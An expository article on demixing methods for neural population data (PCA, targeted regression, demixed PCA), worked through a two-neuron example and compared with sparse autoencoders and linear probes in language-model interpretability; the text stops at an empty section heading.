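# Demixing methods for neural populations and their relation to sparse dictionary learning

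## Mixed responses and the problem of choosing axes

Demixing splits the joint activity of many neurons into a few signals that each depend on one thing, such as a stimulus, a decision or the time since a trial began. Neuroscientists need it because a single neuron's activity rarely depends on just one thing. A neuron in a monkey's prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that supports working memory and planning, may fire more for one stimulus than for another, and also fire more when the animal is about to press one button rather than the other. This property is called mixed selectivity. Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed selectivity*, describe neurons with a single preference as the exception in cortex, common mainly where sensory signals enter and motor commands leave.

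Artificial neural networks pose a similar problem, since a single unit in a trained language model often responds to several unrelated properties of the text. Researchers try to separate these properties with sparse dictionary learning, which approximates each pattern of activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The technique came from neuroscience. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) traces it to work in 1996 and 1997 by Bruno Olshausen and David Field, who explained the responses of cells in the visual cortex as a code in which a few neurons, active together, represent a much larger number of possible signals. Demixing methods and sparse dictionaries rest on the same equation, which does not determine the choice of axes.

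### From spikes to a data array

In a typical experiment, an animal performs a task many times while electrodes record the voltage near its neurons. Software detects brief voltage spikes and assigns each one to a putative neuron by its waveform. Researchers then count the spikes in short windows, or smooth them, to get each neuron's firing rate over time.

The resulting data form an array indexed by neuron, time, condition and trial. Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, work with N neurons, T time points, S stimuli, Q decisions and K trials of each stimulus-decision combination, so the array flattens into a matrix with N rows and K·S·Q·T columns. In one of their datasets, monkeys felt two vibrations on a fingertip, three seconds apart, and pressed one of two buttons to report which had the higher frequency. This dataset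 has 832 neurons and twelve conditions, one for each combination of six possible first frequencies and two possible decisions.

Most analyses first average each neuron's firing rate over all trials of the same condition. This trial average, or peri-stimulus time histogram (PSTH), reduces the matrix to S·Q·T columns and suppresses noise. It also allows all 832 neurons to be combined in one matrix. They came from many sessions on different days, so most were not recorded in the same trials, but every neuron has an average for every condition. Averaging removes all differences between trials of one condition, including slow changes as the animal learns. Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026), in *The geometry of cognition*, list several newer methods that aim to recover this lost structure.

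### Linear and nonlinear mixing

Tye and colleagues define mixed selectivity as consistent activity in a single cell that varies with several statistically independent variables. The mixing is linear if a weighted sum of the variables describes the firing rate, and nonlinear if the effect of one variable depends on the value of another.

Linear and nonlinear mixing have different consequences for the population. Suppose a stimulus S and a context C are each 0 or 1, and three neurons have firing rates r₁ = C, r₂ = S, and r₃. Each of the four combinations of S and C is then a point with coordinates (r₁, r₂, r₃). If the third neuron mixes linearly, with r₃ = 1 − (S + C)/2, the four points lie in a plane, just as they would if it responded to S alone. If instead r₃ = 1 − S·C, the points form a tetrahedron. A downstream cell can then detect whether stimulus and context match by computing the weighted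 sum 3 − r₁ − r₂ − 2r₃, which is 1 when they match and 0 when they don't. No weighted sum can do this in the linear case, which is why theorists regard nonlinear mixing as useful to the brain and not just a nuisance to the experimenter.

Researchers usually test for mixed responses with regression. Qi, Dal Monte and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits*, recorded from macaques that were free to look at each other, and fitted each neuron's firing rate with two variables, what the animal looked at and how socially engaged it was. They then checked whether adding the product of the two variables improved the fit. They classed a neuron as pure if only one variable mattered, linear mixed if both mattered but their product did not, and nonlinear mixed if the product mattered. Linear mixed neurons made up a significant share in only two of the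 four recorded areas, the basolateral amygdala and the anterior cingulate gyrus. Leaving those neurons out made a classifier trained in one situation less accurate in another.

Reviewers of the wider literature disagree with this picture, at least in emphasis. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes purely linear mixing as a marginal finding, and Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, hold that features are almost always mixed nonlinearly to some degree. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how linearity is tested. In practice, a neuron is classed as linear when there is too little evidence for an interaction, so with more trials, neurons classed as linear will tend to be reclassified as nonlinear. The classification also depends on the scale. If a neuron's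 rate is the product of a stimulus effect and a decision effect, the two interact strongly in spikes per second but not at all in the logarithm of the rate.

Counts of mixed neurons deserve similar caution. *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* classified 52% of neurons as mixed and 48% as responsive to a single decision variable, but warned that task structure and correlated predictors shape such figures. For example, if a mouse runs faster in one part of its cage, a neuron that responds only to speed or only to place can seem to respond to both. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for calcium imaging data, attributed a sizeable part of the apparent mixing in the hippocampus to such correlations. The label also depends on how the experimenter defines the variables. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise, which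 is mixed if these count as two variables and pure if praise counts as one.

### One equation and its simplest solution

A made-up pair of neurons shows what a demixing method has to do. Let the stimulus s and the decision d each be +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common, and let the firing rates be

r1 = 10 + 3s + d

r2 = 10 + s + 3d

Both neurons mix the stimulus and the decision linearly. The first depends mostly on the stimulus and the second mostly on the decision, but neither variable can be read cleanly from either neuron alone.

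Nearly every demixing method starts by subtracting each neuron's mean and approximating the resulting matrix X, with one row per neuron, as a product:

X ≈ WZ

Each row of Z is a component, a signal that the neurons share, with one value for every column of X. Each column of W holds the loadings of one component, which are its weights in each neuron's activity. For the pair above, the rows of Z are s and d, the loadings of s are (3, 1) and those of d are (1, 3). The equation is linear, but it can also describe nonlinear mixing. If a neuron's rate included a term 2sd, the product sd would become a third component, although two neurons would then be too few to separate all three.

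Recovering the components from activity requires a second set of weights, the readout axes. Weighting the two centred rates by (3, −1) and dividing by 8 returns s exactly, because the negative weight on the second neuron cancels the contribution of d to the first. Weighting them by the loadings (3, 1) instead gives 10s + 6d, which is still a mixture. A component's loadings and its readout axis coincide only under special conditions.

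Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest way of choosing W and Z. It computes the covariance matrix of the neurons, finds its eigenvectors, and ranks them by eigenvalue, the variance of the data along each one. The first eigenvector is the direction along which the activity varies most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. The same eigenvectors serve as loadings and as readout axes. For any number of components, no other linear method reconstructs X with a smaller squared error.

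For the two neurons, the covariance matrix has 10 on the diagonal and 6 off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues are 16 and 4, so the first principal component accounts for 80% of the variance. The two components are the sum and the difference of the neurons' responses, each divided by √2.

| s | d | r1 | r2 | First principal component | Second principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 14 | 14 | 5.66 | 0 |
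| +1 | −1 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 2.83 |
| −1 | +1 | 8 | 12 | 0 | −2.83 |
| −1 | −1 | 6 | 6 | −5.66 | 0 |

The two components reconstruct the data perfectly but fail to separate stimulus from decision. The first is proportional to s + d and the second to s − d, so each depends equally on stimulus and decision and is more mixed than either neuron. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't use the labels s and d, and the direction of greatest variance happens to lie between the s and d directions.

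Another difficulty is that the largest source of variance in real recordings is often of no interest to the experimenter. Across four datasets from monkeys and rats, Kobak and colleagues found that 65–90% of the signal variance came from activity that rose and fell over the trial in the same way whatever the stimulus or decision. The leading principal components therefore tend to capture these shared changes over time. In the vibration task, the first six components captured 69% of the variance of the 832 neurons, and several of them still mixed stimulus with decision.

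### Why reconstruction cannot choose the axes

PCA at least returns a definite answer, provided that no two eigenvalues are equal. It does so by convention, because it insists on perpendicular directions in order of variance. The equation itself is far more permissive. Let R be any invertible matrix with as many rows and columns as there are components. Then

WZ = (WR)(R⁻¹Z)

and the new loadings WR with the new components R⁻¹Z reconstruct the data exactly as well as the old ones. The literature calls this the rotation ambiguity, although R may stretch and shear as well as rotate. For the two neurons, one choice of R turns s and d into the principal components. Another choice, R = W⁻¹, turns the loadings into the identity matrix and the components into the centred firing rates themselves, so the original neurons are also among the solutions. What the data determine, when the components are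 fewer than the neurons, is the subspace in which the activity lies. The axes within it remain free.

Requiring the components to be uncorrelated and of equal variance narrows the choice of axes but does not determine them. The variables s and d meet this requirement, but so does the same pair rotated by any angle, such as (s + d)/√2 and (s − d)/√2 at 45 degrees. All of these pairs fit the data perfectly, so quality of fit cannot distinguish them.

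Each method therefore adds an assumption. Regression methods and demixed PCA use the experimenter's labels to look for directions that vary with the stimulus or the decision. Tensor component analysis uses the structure of repeated trials, assuming that a component keeps the same neurons and time course while its strength changes from trial to trial. Sparse methods assume that few components are active at any one time, or for any one input. Methods for extracting cells from microscopy videos rely on nonnegativity, because neither a cell's outline nor its fluorescence can fall below zero. Independent component analysis looks for components that are statistically independent. Under suitable conditions, some of these assumptions determine the components uniquely, up to order, sign and scale.

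A unique solution can still be wrong, as the two neurons show. The signals s and d are independent, whereas s + d and s − d are uncorrelated but dependent, because whenever one of them is nonzero, the other is zero. A method that looks for independent signals will therefore recover s and d. But s and d are both active in every condition, while exactly one of s + d and s − d is, so a method that looks for the sparsest description of these data will recover the mixed axes that PCA found. Both methods would be working correctly, but they rest on different assumptions about how the signals arise, and the recording alone cannot show which assumption is right.

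### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Work on artificial networks usually starts from a different worry, that there are more signals than axes. Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as directions that overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the activity as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature, and ask whether those values are recoverable despite the overlap. Sparsity is what makes recovery plausible: if few features are active at once, they seldom interfere. Dictionary learning estimates the directions from the activity alone, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is its most common form in this field. It is a network with one hidden layer that computes a code f from an activity vector x, and then a reconstruction x̂ from the code:

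f = ReLU(A(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Bf + b

Here A and B are weight matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

that is, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the code, with λ setting the exchange rate between them. The columns of B usually have a fixed length, since training could otherwise evade the penalty by shrinking the code and enlarging the columns. Apart from the constant b, this is X ≈ WZ again, with B as the loadings, the codes as the components, and typically many more components than neurons.

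Mixed selectivity and superposition are easy to confuse, because both produce units that respond to several things. Shi and colleagues distinguish them with an example in which two features are stored along the axes of two neurons and the whole arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the two directions are still perpendicular, and rotating back recovers everything. Mixed responses therefore do not prove superposition. The pair r1 and r2 is a borderline case. Its loadings (3, 1) and (1, 3) overlap and both variables are recoverable, so it meets both parts of the formal definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues adopt. But two variables fit in two dimensions, so there is no crowding. A sparse autoencoder with four hidden units would still give a crowded description. The exact reconstruction with the smallest penalty gives each of the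 four conditions its own unit, and no unit represents the stimulus or the decision.

Demixing and sparse dictionary learning use "encoder" and "decoder" in opposite senses. Kobak and colleagues call the matrix that compresses neural activity into components the decoder, because it decodes the stimulus or the decision from the neurons, and they call the matrix that rebuilds the activity the encoder. In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder compresses and the decoder rebuilds. Shi and colleagues, writing on superposition, treat features as the starting point, so they call the step from activity to features decoding and count a sparse autoencoder's encoder as a decoder.

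| Step | Neutral term | Demixed PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From activity to components | Readout axis | Decoder | Encoder | Decoder |
| From components to activity | Loading | Encoder | Decoder | Encoder |

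## Targeted dimensionality reduction by regression on task variables

An experimenter usually knows what the animal saw and what it chose, so the most direct way to define the axes is to use those labels. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) did this in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, with a method now known as targeted dimensionality reduction (TDR). It estimates how strongly each neuron depends on each labelled variable, uses the estimates to construct one direction per variable in the space of all neurons, and projects the population's activity onto those directions.

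The method starts with a separate linear regression for every neuron at every time in the trial. If r(k) is the neuron's normalised firing rate on trial k, then

r(k) = β₀ + β₁·choice(k) + β₂·motion(k) + β₃·colour(k) + β₄·context(k) + noise

where the four variables are those of their experiment, described below. For one variable at one time, the coefficients of all N neurons form a vector with N entries. This vector estimates the variable's loadings, since each entry is the change in one neuron's rate when the variable goes up by one.

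Single coefficients are noisy. Mante and colleagues therefore ran PCA on the trial-averaged activity, kept the first 12 components, and removed the part of each coefficient vector that lay outside the subspace they span. In symbols, they multiplied the vector by

D = p₁p₁ᵀ + p₂p₂ᵀ + … + p₁₂p₁₂ᵀ

where pᵢ is the i-th principal direction. The length of the denoised vector rises and falls over the trial with the influence of the variable, and the method keeps only the vector from the time when it is longest. This leaves one vector per variable.

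These vectors generally overlap, so the next step makes them perpendicular with the Gram–Schmidt procedure. It keeps the first vector, subtracts from the second its projection onto the first, subtracts from the third its projections onto the first two, and so on. Projecting the neurons' trial-averaged rates onto each resulting axis gives one time course per variable and condition.

### The order of the axes

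In the two-neuron example, r1 = 10 + 3s + d and r2 = 10 + s + 3d, regression recovers the loadings exactly: (3, 1) for the stimulus and (1, 3) for the decision. Using (3, 1) as a readout axis gives the same mixture as before, s + 0.6d after scaling. Gram–Schmidt with the stimulus first leaves this axis unchanged, so the stimulus readout stays mixed. For the decision axis, the projection of (1, 3) onto (3, 1) is 0.6 × (3, 1), and subtracting it leaves (−0.8, 2.4), which points along (−1, 3). Weighting the rates by (−1, 3) gives 8d, which depends only on the decision.

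| Axes | Stimulus reading | Decision reading |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings, unchanged | (3, 1) gives s + 0.6d | (1, 3) gives d + 0.6s |
| Gram–Schmidt, stimulus first | (3, 1) gives s + 0.6d | (−1, 3) gives d |
| Gram–Schmidt, decision first | (3, −1) gives s | (1, 3) gives d + 0.6s |
| Inverse of the loading matrix | (3, −1) gives s | (−1, 3) gives d |

Clean axes exist for both variables, but they are not perpendicular, so Gram–Schmidt cannot return both in either order. With more variables, each axis is perpendicular to the loadings of the variables before it, so the projection onto it is free of those variables but can contain any that come later. Only the last projection is sure to be clean. Mante and colleagues put choice first, which was safer for their purposes because a signal along the motion axis could then not simply reflect the animal's choice.

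The denoising step can also discard information about the task variables. Keeping only the first principal component of the two neurons, which weights them equally, would turn both loading vectors into (2, 2) and make the stimulus indistinguishable from the decision. Keeping twelve components for hundreds of neurons is far less drastic, but it can still remove a variable that the population encodes in low-variance directions. One way to check for this is to vary the number of components. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* applied the procedure to recordings from the human brain with 12 components, then repeated it with 2 and with 20.

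### Motion, colour and the irrelevant input

Mante and colleagues trained two macaques, A and F, to watch a display of coloured moving dots for 750 milliseconds and then look at one of two targets. A cue told the monkey whether to report the direction in which most dots moved or their prevalent colour. The strength of each signal varied at random from trial to trial, and the correct answer for the same display could differ between the two contexts. The monkeys mostly ignored the irrelevant feature. The team recorded 388 single neurons and 1,014 clusters of spikes that could not be assigned to one neuron, in and around the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements.

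Mante and colleagues found that the motion signal was still present in prefrontal cortex when the monkey was judging colour, contrary to a common hypothesis that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it gets there. Strong irrelevant motion pushed the population further along the motion axis than relevant motion of medium strength, even though the irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the choice and the relevant motion had a large one. Irrelevant inputs were somewhat weaker than relevant ones, but the difference was too small to explain the behaviour. Mante and colleagues concluded that selection takes place within prefrontal cortex, and used a trained recurrent network to propose a mechanism.

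The trajectories were reliable. When the researchers split the trials in two and repeated the whole estimation on each half, the responses from one half explained 94% of the variance in the other. But the result for colour held only in monkey A. In monkey F, the coefficients for colour and choice were strongly correlated, so removing the colour vector's overlap with choice left little of it, and the researchers could neither confirm nor rule out early filtering of colour.

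Later work has weakened the inference that if the irrelevant input is present, context has not changed the input. Following an argument by Pagan and colleagues, Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, note that a network may accumulate only the part of an input that lies along one direction. Context can shrink that part and leave the rest intact. They trained networks that could solve the task only in this way, and TDR still showed a clear irrelevant signal in them. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted models to the monkeys' prefrontal responses. A model in which context changed the recurrent dynamics performed as well as one in which it subtly changed the inputs.

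The strength of the irrelevant signal may also depend on the task. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025), monkeys judged either the shape or the colour of an object, in blocks whose rule they had to discover. Prefrontal activity carried less information about a feature when it was irrelevant.

### Several dimensions for one variable

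TDR assigns each variable a single direction, taken from a single time. If the population encodes motion with one pattern of activity early in the trial and another pattern later, the motion reading will fade even though the information is still there. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020), in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multi-dimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making*, reanalysed the same recordings with a model that allows for this. For a trial on which the task variables take the values x₁ to x_P, the activity Y, with a row per neuron and a column per time point, is

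Y = x₁W₁S₁ + x₂W₂S₂ + … + x_PW_PS_P + noise

The product W_pS_p is the full table of regression coefficients for variable p, across all neurons and times. TDR keeps one column of this table. Model-based TDR instead approximates the whole table with a few patterns (the columns of W_p) and a time course for each (the rows of S_p). With one pattern, the variable's signal can only grow, shrink or change sign along a fixed line, but with two or more its direction can change over time.

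To fit the model, Aoi and colleagues gave the weights W a Gaussian prior and averaged over them, which left only the time courses and each neuron's noise level to estimate. They added patterns one at a time using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Every variable needed at least two dimensions, and at least three in monkey A.

This changed the interpretation of the stimulus signals. Mante and colleagues had seen the motion and colour signals rise and then die away before the dots disappeared, and had suggested that the inputs weaken once the animal has decided. In the new analysis, the signals persisted but rotated into other directions, and the original TDR axes matched only the early part of the code. Stimulus decoding stopped improving around the time the rotation began. Choice decoding exceeded 95% accuracy 300 to 350 milliseconds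 after the dots appeared, less than halfway through the display. The rotations were less consistent for colour in monkey F, which had also been unclear before.

Mante and colleagues had checked for a changing code by re-estimating the axes at each time, and had found that the fixed axes explained about as much variance. The two results are hard to reconcile fully, because the newer model also gives each variable a single direction at any one moment. My best guess is that they differ because of statistical power, since a fit that pools all time points can pick up weak late signals that separate regressions miss because of noise.

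The newer model does not force the variables' directions to be perpendicular. This matters because the weights for motion and for colour were both correlated with those for choice, and decoding by maximum likelihood could take these overlaps into account. For the two neurons, estimating s and d jointly in this way gives the clean axes in the last row of the table. Aoi and colleagues needed an order only when they plotted the trajectories, because there they made the subspaces perpendicular to the main choice axis.

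### What labels buy and what they cost

The experimenter chooses the regression variables in advance, so each axis corresponds to a named variable. These variables can be continuous, and they need not be visible in the stimulus. *Neural dynamics of reversal learning in the prefrontal cortex* regressed activity on the probability that the rewarded option had switched, which the animal had to infer. *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex* used the size of an offered benefit, the choice to accept or reject it, and the product of the two. Regression can therefore also accommodate nonlinear mixing, provided that the experimenter includes the product as a regressor.

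That proviso is the main weakness, because the regression does not identify relevant variables that the analyst leaves out. Aoi and colleagues noticed from plots of individual neurons that some responded more steeply to motion in one direction than in the other, and added the absolute strength of motion and colour as extra variables. The fit improved considerably in monkey A.

Omitting a variable can also distort the estimated loadings of the variables that are included. Suppose the experimenter labels only the stimulus in the two-neuron example, and the stimulus and the animal's decision have a correlation of 0.5. The estimated stimulus loadings are then (3 + 0.5, 1 + 1.5) = (3.5, 2.5) instead of (3, 1), because the regression attributes part of the decision's effect to the stimulus. Including both variables removes the error only if the data contain enough trials on which they disagree.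 Mante and colleagues ran their regressions on incorrect as well as correct trials, which helps separate the effects of choice and evidence.

Regression on labels also discards variance. The four task axes left out the activity common to all conditions, which made up most of the signal in the datasets of Kobak and colleagues. Unsupervised methods have the opposite fault, because their components may have nothing to do with the task, as *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* points out. The same paper notes that targeted methods find only correlations with task variables, so activity along a targeted axis may not drive behaviour.

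### Linear probes and the two kinds of weight

Researchers who study language models use a similar method, the linear probe. They run the model on labelled text, record the activity vector x at some layer, and fit weights w and a bias b so that w·x + b predicts the label, for example whether a statement is true. Tafazoli and colleagues used the same kind of tool when they trained classifiers to predict an object's colour category from firing rates.

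Probes share the strengths and weaknesses of targeted regression. Each is trained to detect one chosen property, typically along a single direction, and ignores the rest of the activity. Probes cannot reveal a property that nobody labelled, and when two properties occur together in the training text, a probe for one can detect the other instead. Tafazoli and colleagues guarded against this confusion by balancing their trials so that colour did not predict shape. A probe's accuracy shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

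TDR predicts activity from the task variables and so estimates loadings, whereas a probe predicts a variable from activity and so estimates a readout axis. For the two neurons, the least-squares probe for the stimulus has weights (3, −1)/8, so the second neuron gets a negative weight even though the stimulus excites it.

A probe can put as much weight on a unit that carries no information about the label as on one that does. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study, gives an example in which one measurement equals the target minus some noise and another equals the noise alone. Adding the two with equal weights predicts the target perfectly.

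Stefan Haufe and colleagues published a remedy in 2014, now called the Haufe transformation. As *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* sets it out, one multiplies the readout weights W by the covariance Σₓ of the recorded activity and divides by the covariance Σₛ of the decoded variable:

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹

For the two neurons, Σₓ has 10 on the diagonal and 6 off it, and Σₛ is 1. Multiplying (3, −1)/8 by Σₓ gives (3, 1), the stimulus loadings. In the imaging example, the noise measurement's weight becomes zero.

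The distinction matters when one wants to change a network's activity as well as read it. Adding the loadings (3, 1) to the two rates raises s by 1 and leaves d unchanged. Adding (3, −1), the direction of the probe's weights, raises s by 1.25 but also lowers d by 0.75. Intervening along an accurate probe's weights can therefore change a variable that the probe was designed to exclude.

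## Demixed principal component analysis

Demixed principal component analysis (dPCA) aims to capture most of the activity, which targeted regression leaves out, along named axes that don't mix the variables as PCA's do. It uses the experimenter's labels to split the activity into parts that depend on time, stimulus, decision or their combination, and then finds a few components that reconstruct each part. Christian Machens and collaborators published early versions in 2010 and 2011. Kobak and colleagues, including Machens, replaced them in 2016 with the version described here.

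### Splitting the activity by averaging

Let x(t, s, d, k) be the firing rate of one neuron at time t on trial k, when the stimulus is s and the decision is d. Let m(t, s, d) be its average over trials, and let m with fewer arguments be the average over everything missing from the brackets. So m(t) is the neuron's average time course across all conditions, and m alone is its mean rate. After subtracting m, the rate splits exactly into five parts, the first four of which are called marginalizations:

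| Part | Formula |
|---|---|
| Time (condition-independent) | m(t) − m |
| Stimulus | m(t, s) − m(t) |
| Decision | m(t, d) − m(t) |
| Interaction | m(t, s, d) − m(t, s) − m(t, d) + m(t) |
| Noise | x(t, s, d, k) − m(t, s, d) |

The interaction is what remains of the condition averages after subtracting the separate effects of stimulus and decision. Analysis of variance uses the same split, except that it separates the constant effect of a stimulus from the way that effect changes during the trial. dPCA combines the two because neural signals nearly always change over time.

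Unlike linear regression, this split makes no assumption about the shape of a neuron's tuning. Suppose a neuron fires most at a middle frequency and equally little at low and high ones. A regression on frequency gives it a slope of zero, but its response appears in full in m(t, s). In the method's preprint, *Demixed principal component analysis of population activity in higher cortical areas*, Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2014) give the risk of missing such nonlinear structure as a reason to avoid a parametric model.

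Applying the split to every neuron gives one matrix Xφ per part, each the same size as the full data matrix X. If every condition has the same number of trials, the parts are uncorrelated, and the variance of the population is the sum of their variances. For the two neurons r1 = 10 + 3s + d and r2 = 10 + s + 3d, which have no time course, the stimulus part is (3s, s), the decision part is (d, 3d), and the other parts are zero.

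### Reconstructing each part from the whole

For every part φ except the noise, dPCA looks for a matrix Dφ of readout axes and a matrix Fφ of loadings that make the following sum as small as possible:

L = Σφ ‖Xφ − FφDφX‖²

The target is one part of the activity, but the input is all of it. This matters because a downstream cell receives the whole activity, and so does anyone decoding a single trial. A readout applied to Xφ alone would always look perfectly demixed, since the averaging has already removed the other variables. Because the parts are uncorrelated, each term of the sum equals

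‖Xφ − FφDφXφ‖² + ‖FφDφ(X − Xφ)‖²

The left-hand term is the variance that the components miss in the wanted part, and the right-hand term is the variance that leaks in from other variables and from noise.

The parts share no unknowns, so each has its own solution, in three steps:

1. Regress the part on the full activity, with no limit on the number of components: A = XφXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.
2. Run PCA on the prediction AX and keep the leading q directions as the columns of a matrix U.
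3. Set Fφ = U and Dφ = UᵀA.

Statisticians call this reduced-rank regression. It works because the errors of an ordinary regression are uncorrelated with any linear function of X. Limiting the number of components therefore adds only the squared distance between AX and its low-rank approximation to the error, and PCA minimises that distance. The solution has a closed form, so there is no iterative search that could stop at a poor solution, and extracting more components does not change those already found.

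For the stimulus part of the two neurons, the first step gives a matrix A with rows (9, −3)/8 and (3, −1)/8, which is already the product of the column (3, 1) and the row (3, −1)/8. The row is the readout, and applying it to the centred rates gives s with no contribution from d. The column is the loading, and multiplying it by s gives exactly the stimulus part, (3s, s). Strictly, dPCA shortens the loading to unit length and stretches the readout to match, which leaves the product unchanged. For the decision, the readout is (−1, 3)/8 and the loading is (1, 3).

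### Why readouts and loadings must differ

The stimulus loading (3, 1) and the decision loading (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees, which is why reading the activity along (3, 1) gave a mixture in the earlier calculations. The data determine the stimulus loading, but the method can choose the readout axis freely. To isolate the stimulus, that axis must be perpendicular to the decision loading. The axis (3, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 3), so the decision cancels.

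With many components, the same logic leads to the pseudo-inverse, which generalises the matrix inverse to non-square matrices. Kobak and colleagues found that they could closely approximate dPCA by running PCA on each part separately, stacking the loadings into one matrix, and using its pseudo-inverse as the readouts. In their data, ten loadings per part worked well. Too few gave poor demixing, and too many caused the readouts to fit noise.

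The 2010 and 2011 versions used the same perpendicular axes to read out the activity and to reconstruct it. The simplest version, for two variables, subtracts one part's covariance matrix from the other's and takes the eigenvectors of the difference as its axes. For the two neurons, the difference between the stimulus and decision covariances has 8 and −8 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors lie along the axes of the two original neurons, so the method returns the original data. It assigns neuron 1's axis to the stimulus, and 90% of the variance along that axis comes from the stimulus and 10% from the decision. No other pair of perpendicular axes separates the stimulus from the decision better on average.

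Real recordings show the same weakness in milder form. Kobak and colleagues measured demixing by the largest share of a component's variance that belongs to any one part, an index that runs from 0.25 for an even mixture of four parts to 1 for perfect demixing. These are the averages for the vibration task:

| What the index describes | Average demixing index |
|---|---|
| Single neurons | 0.55 |
| First 15 principal components | 0.76 |
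| First 15 components, 2011 version | 0.95 |
| First 15 components, 2016 version | 0.98 |

The gap between the last two rows is small but statistically significant, and it was also significant in the team's other datasets. In one of those datasets, the 2011 version found no decision component. The new version also demixed better than targeted regression, even though the researchers hand-picked the most favourable order of the regression axes for each dataset.

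The sparse autoencoder described earlier has the same freedom because its matrices A and B are separate. Its encoder row for a feature can therefore differ in direction from the feature's decoder column to cancel interference from overlapping features.

dPCA is also different from a classifier, although both produce readouts. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier, looks for axes that recover the label, whereas dPCA looks for axes that recover the average activity that goes with the label. If two stimuli evoke similar activity and a third evokes something very different, the classifier may space all three evenly, while dPCA roughly preserves the distances. In practice the two methods gave very similar components on all the recordings that Kobak and colleagues tried. They suggest that this was because the responses to different stimuli happened to be evenly spaced and the decisions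 were binary.

### Noise and unequal numbers of trials

With hundreds of neurons and few trials, the regression step can fit noise. Kobak and colleagues therefore added a ridge penalty, μ‖FφDφ‖², which keeps the weights small. The penalty changes the regression to A = XφXᵀ(XXᵀ + μI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. They chose μ by cross-validation, holding out one random trial per neuron and condition and checking how well the held-out trials predicted the averages of the rest.

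Unequal trial counts are a more serious problem. Animals make their own decisions, so some conditions have far fewer trials than others. In a toy example, the activity of two neurons was uncorrelated when all four conditions had 10 trials, but had a correlation of 0.8 when two of them had 100. The parts of the decomposition are then no longer uncorrelated, so their variances do not sum to the total variance.

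The repair is to work with condition averages, counting each condition once however many trials it has, and to add the noise back as a separate term. With X̃ for the matrix of averages, S·Q·T for its number of columns (stimuli times decisions times time points), and C for the noise covariance averaged over conditions and times, the loss for one part becomes

‖X̃φ − FφDφX̃‖² + SQT‖FφDφC^½‖² + μ‖FφDφ‖²

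Averaging the condition means also removes the bias that arose when a regression omitted the decision. It gives the stimulus loadings (3, 1) instead of (3.5, 2.5), as long as every combination of s and d occurs at least once.

Because the neurons were recorded in separate sessions, Kobak and colleagues could not measure the noise covariances between them. They set these covariances to zero and kept each neuron's noise variance. The resulting diagonal matrix probably acts as a penalty itself, which would explain why adding a ridge term hardly improved the fit. The ridge term may matter more in simultaneous recordings, and the readouts may also differ there, because correlated noise changes which weights are best.

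### Four recordings

Kobak and colleagues applied the method to two recordings from monkey prefrontal cortex and two from rat orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in evaluating outcomes.

| Task | Neurons | Conditions | Main content of the interaction part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkeys compare two vibrations | 832 | 6 frequencies × 2 decisions | Weak |
| Monkeys compare the positions of two squares | 956 | 5 positions × 2 decisions | Position of the second square |
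| Rats choose a side by odour | 437 | 2 odours × 2 choices | Reward or its absence |
| Rats choose a side by odour mixture | 214 | 4 mixtures × 2 choices | Reward, and apparent confidence |

In the vibration task, two components built by targeted regression, one for the stimulus and one for the decision, capture 22% of the variance of the trial-averaged rates, while the first six principal components capture 69%. dPCA captures almost as much cumulative variance as PCA, but nearly every dPCA component depends on only one part.

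Condition-independent activity made up 65–90% of the signal variance across the four recordings. Part of it is probably a general rise in firing when something happens in the trial. Kobak and colleagues also mention breathing, pupil size and body movements as possible sources, since these can follow the rhythm of a task without the experimenter controlling them.

The stimulus signal in the vibration task spanned several components. In the preprint, Kobak and colleagues describe three that have the same graded tuning to frequency, one active mainly during the first vibration, one during the delay and one during the second vibration. The direction that encodes frequency therefore changes during the trial. Aoi and colleagues later found the same for motion and colour, using a different method.

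Earlier recordings from the same laboratory provided a negative control for the squares task. The monkeys had not yet been trained, so they saw the squares but had no decision to report. dPCA of these recordings found stimulus components but no decision components and no components that held the stimulus in memory. Labelling data by a variable therefore does not guarantee that dPCA will find a component for it, although distinguishing a weak component from noise requires a comparison with shuffled data.

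### Components that are not what their label suggests

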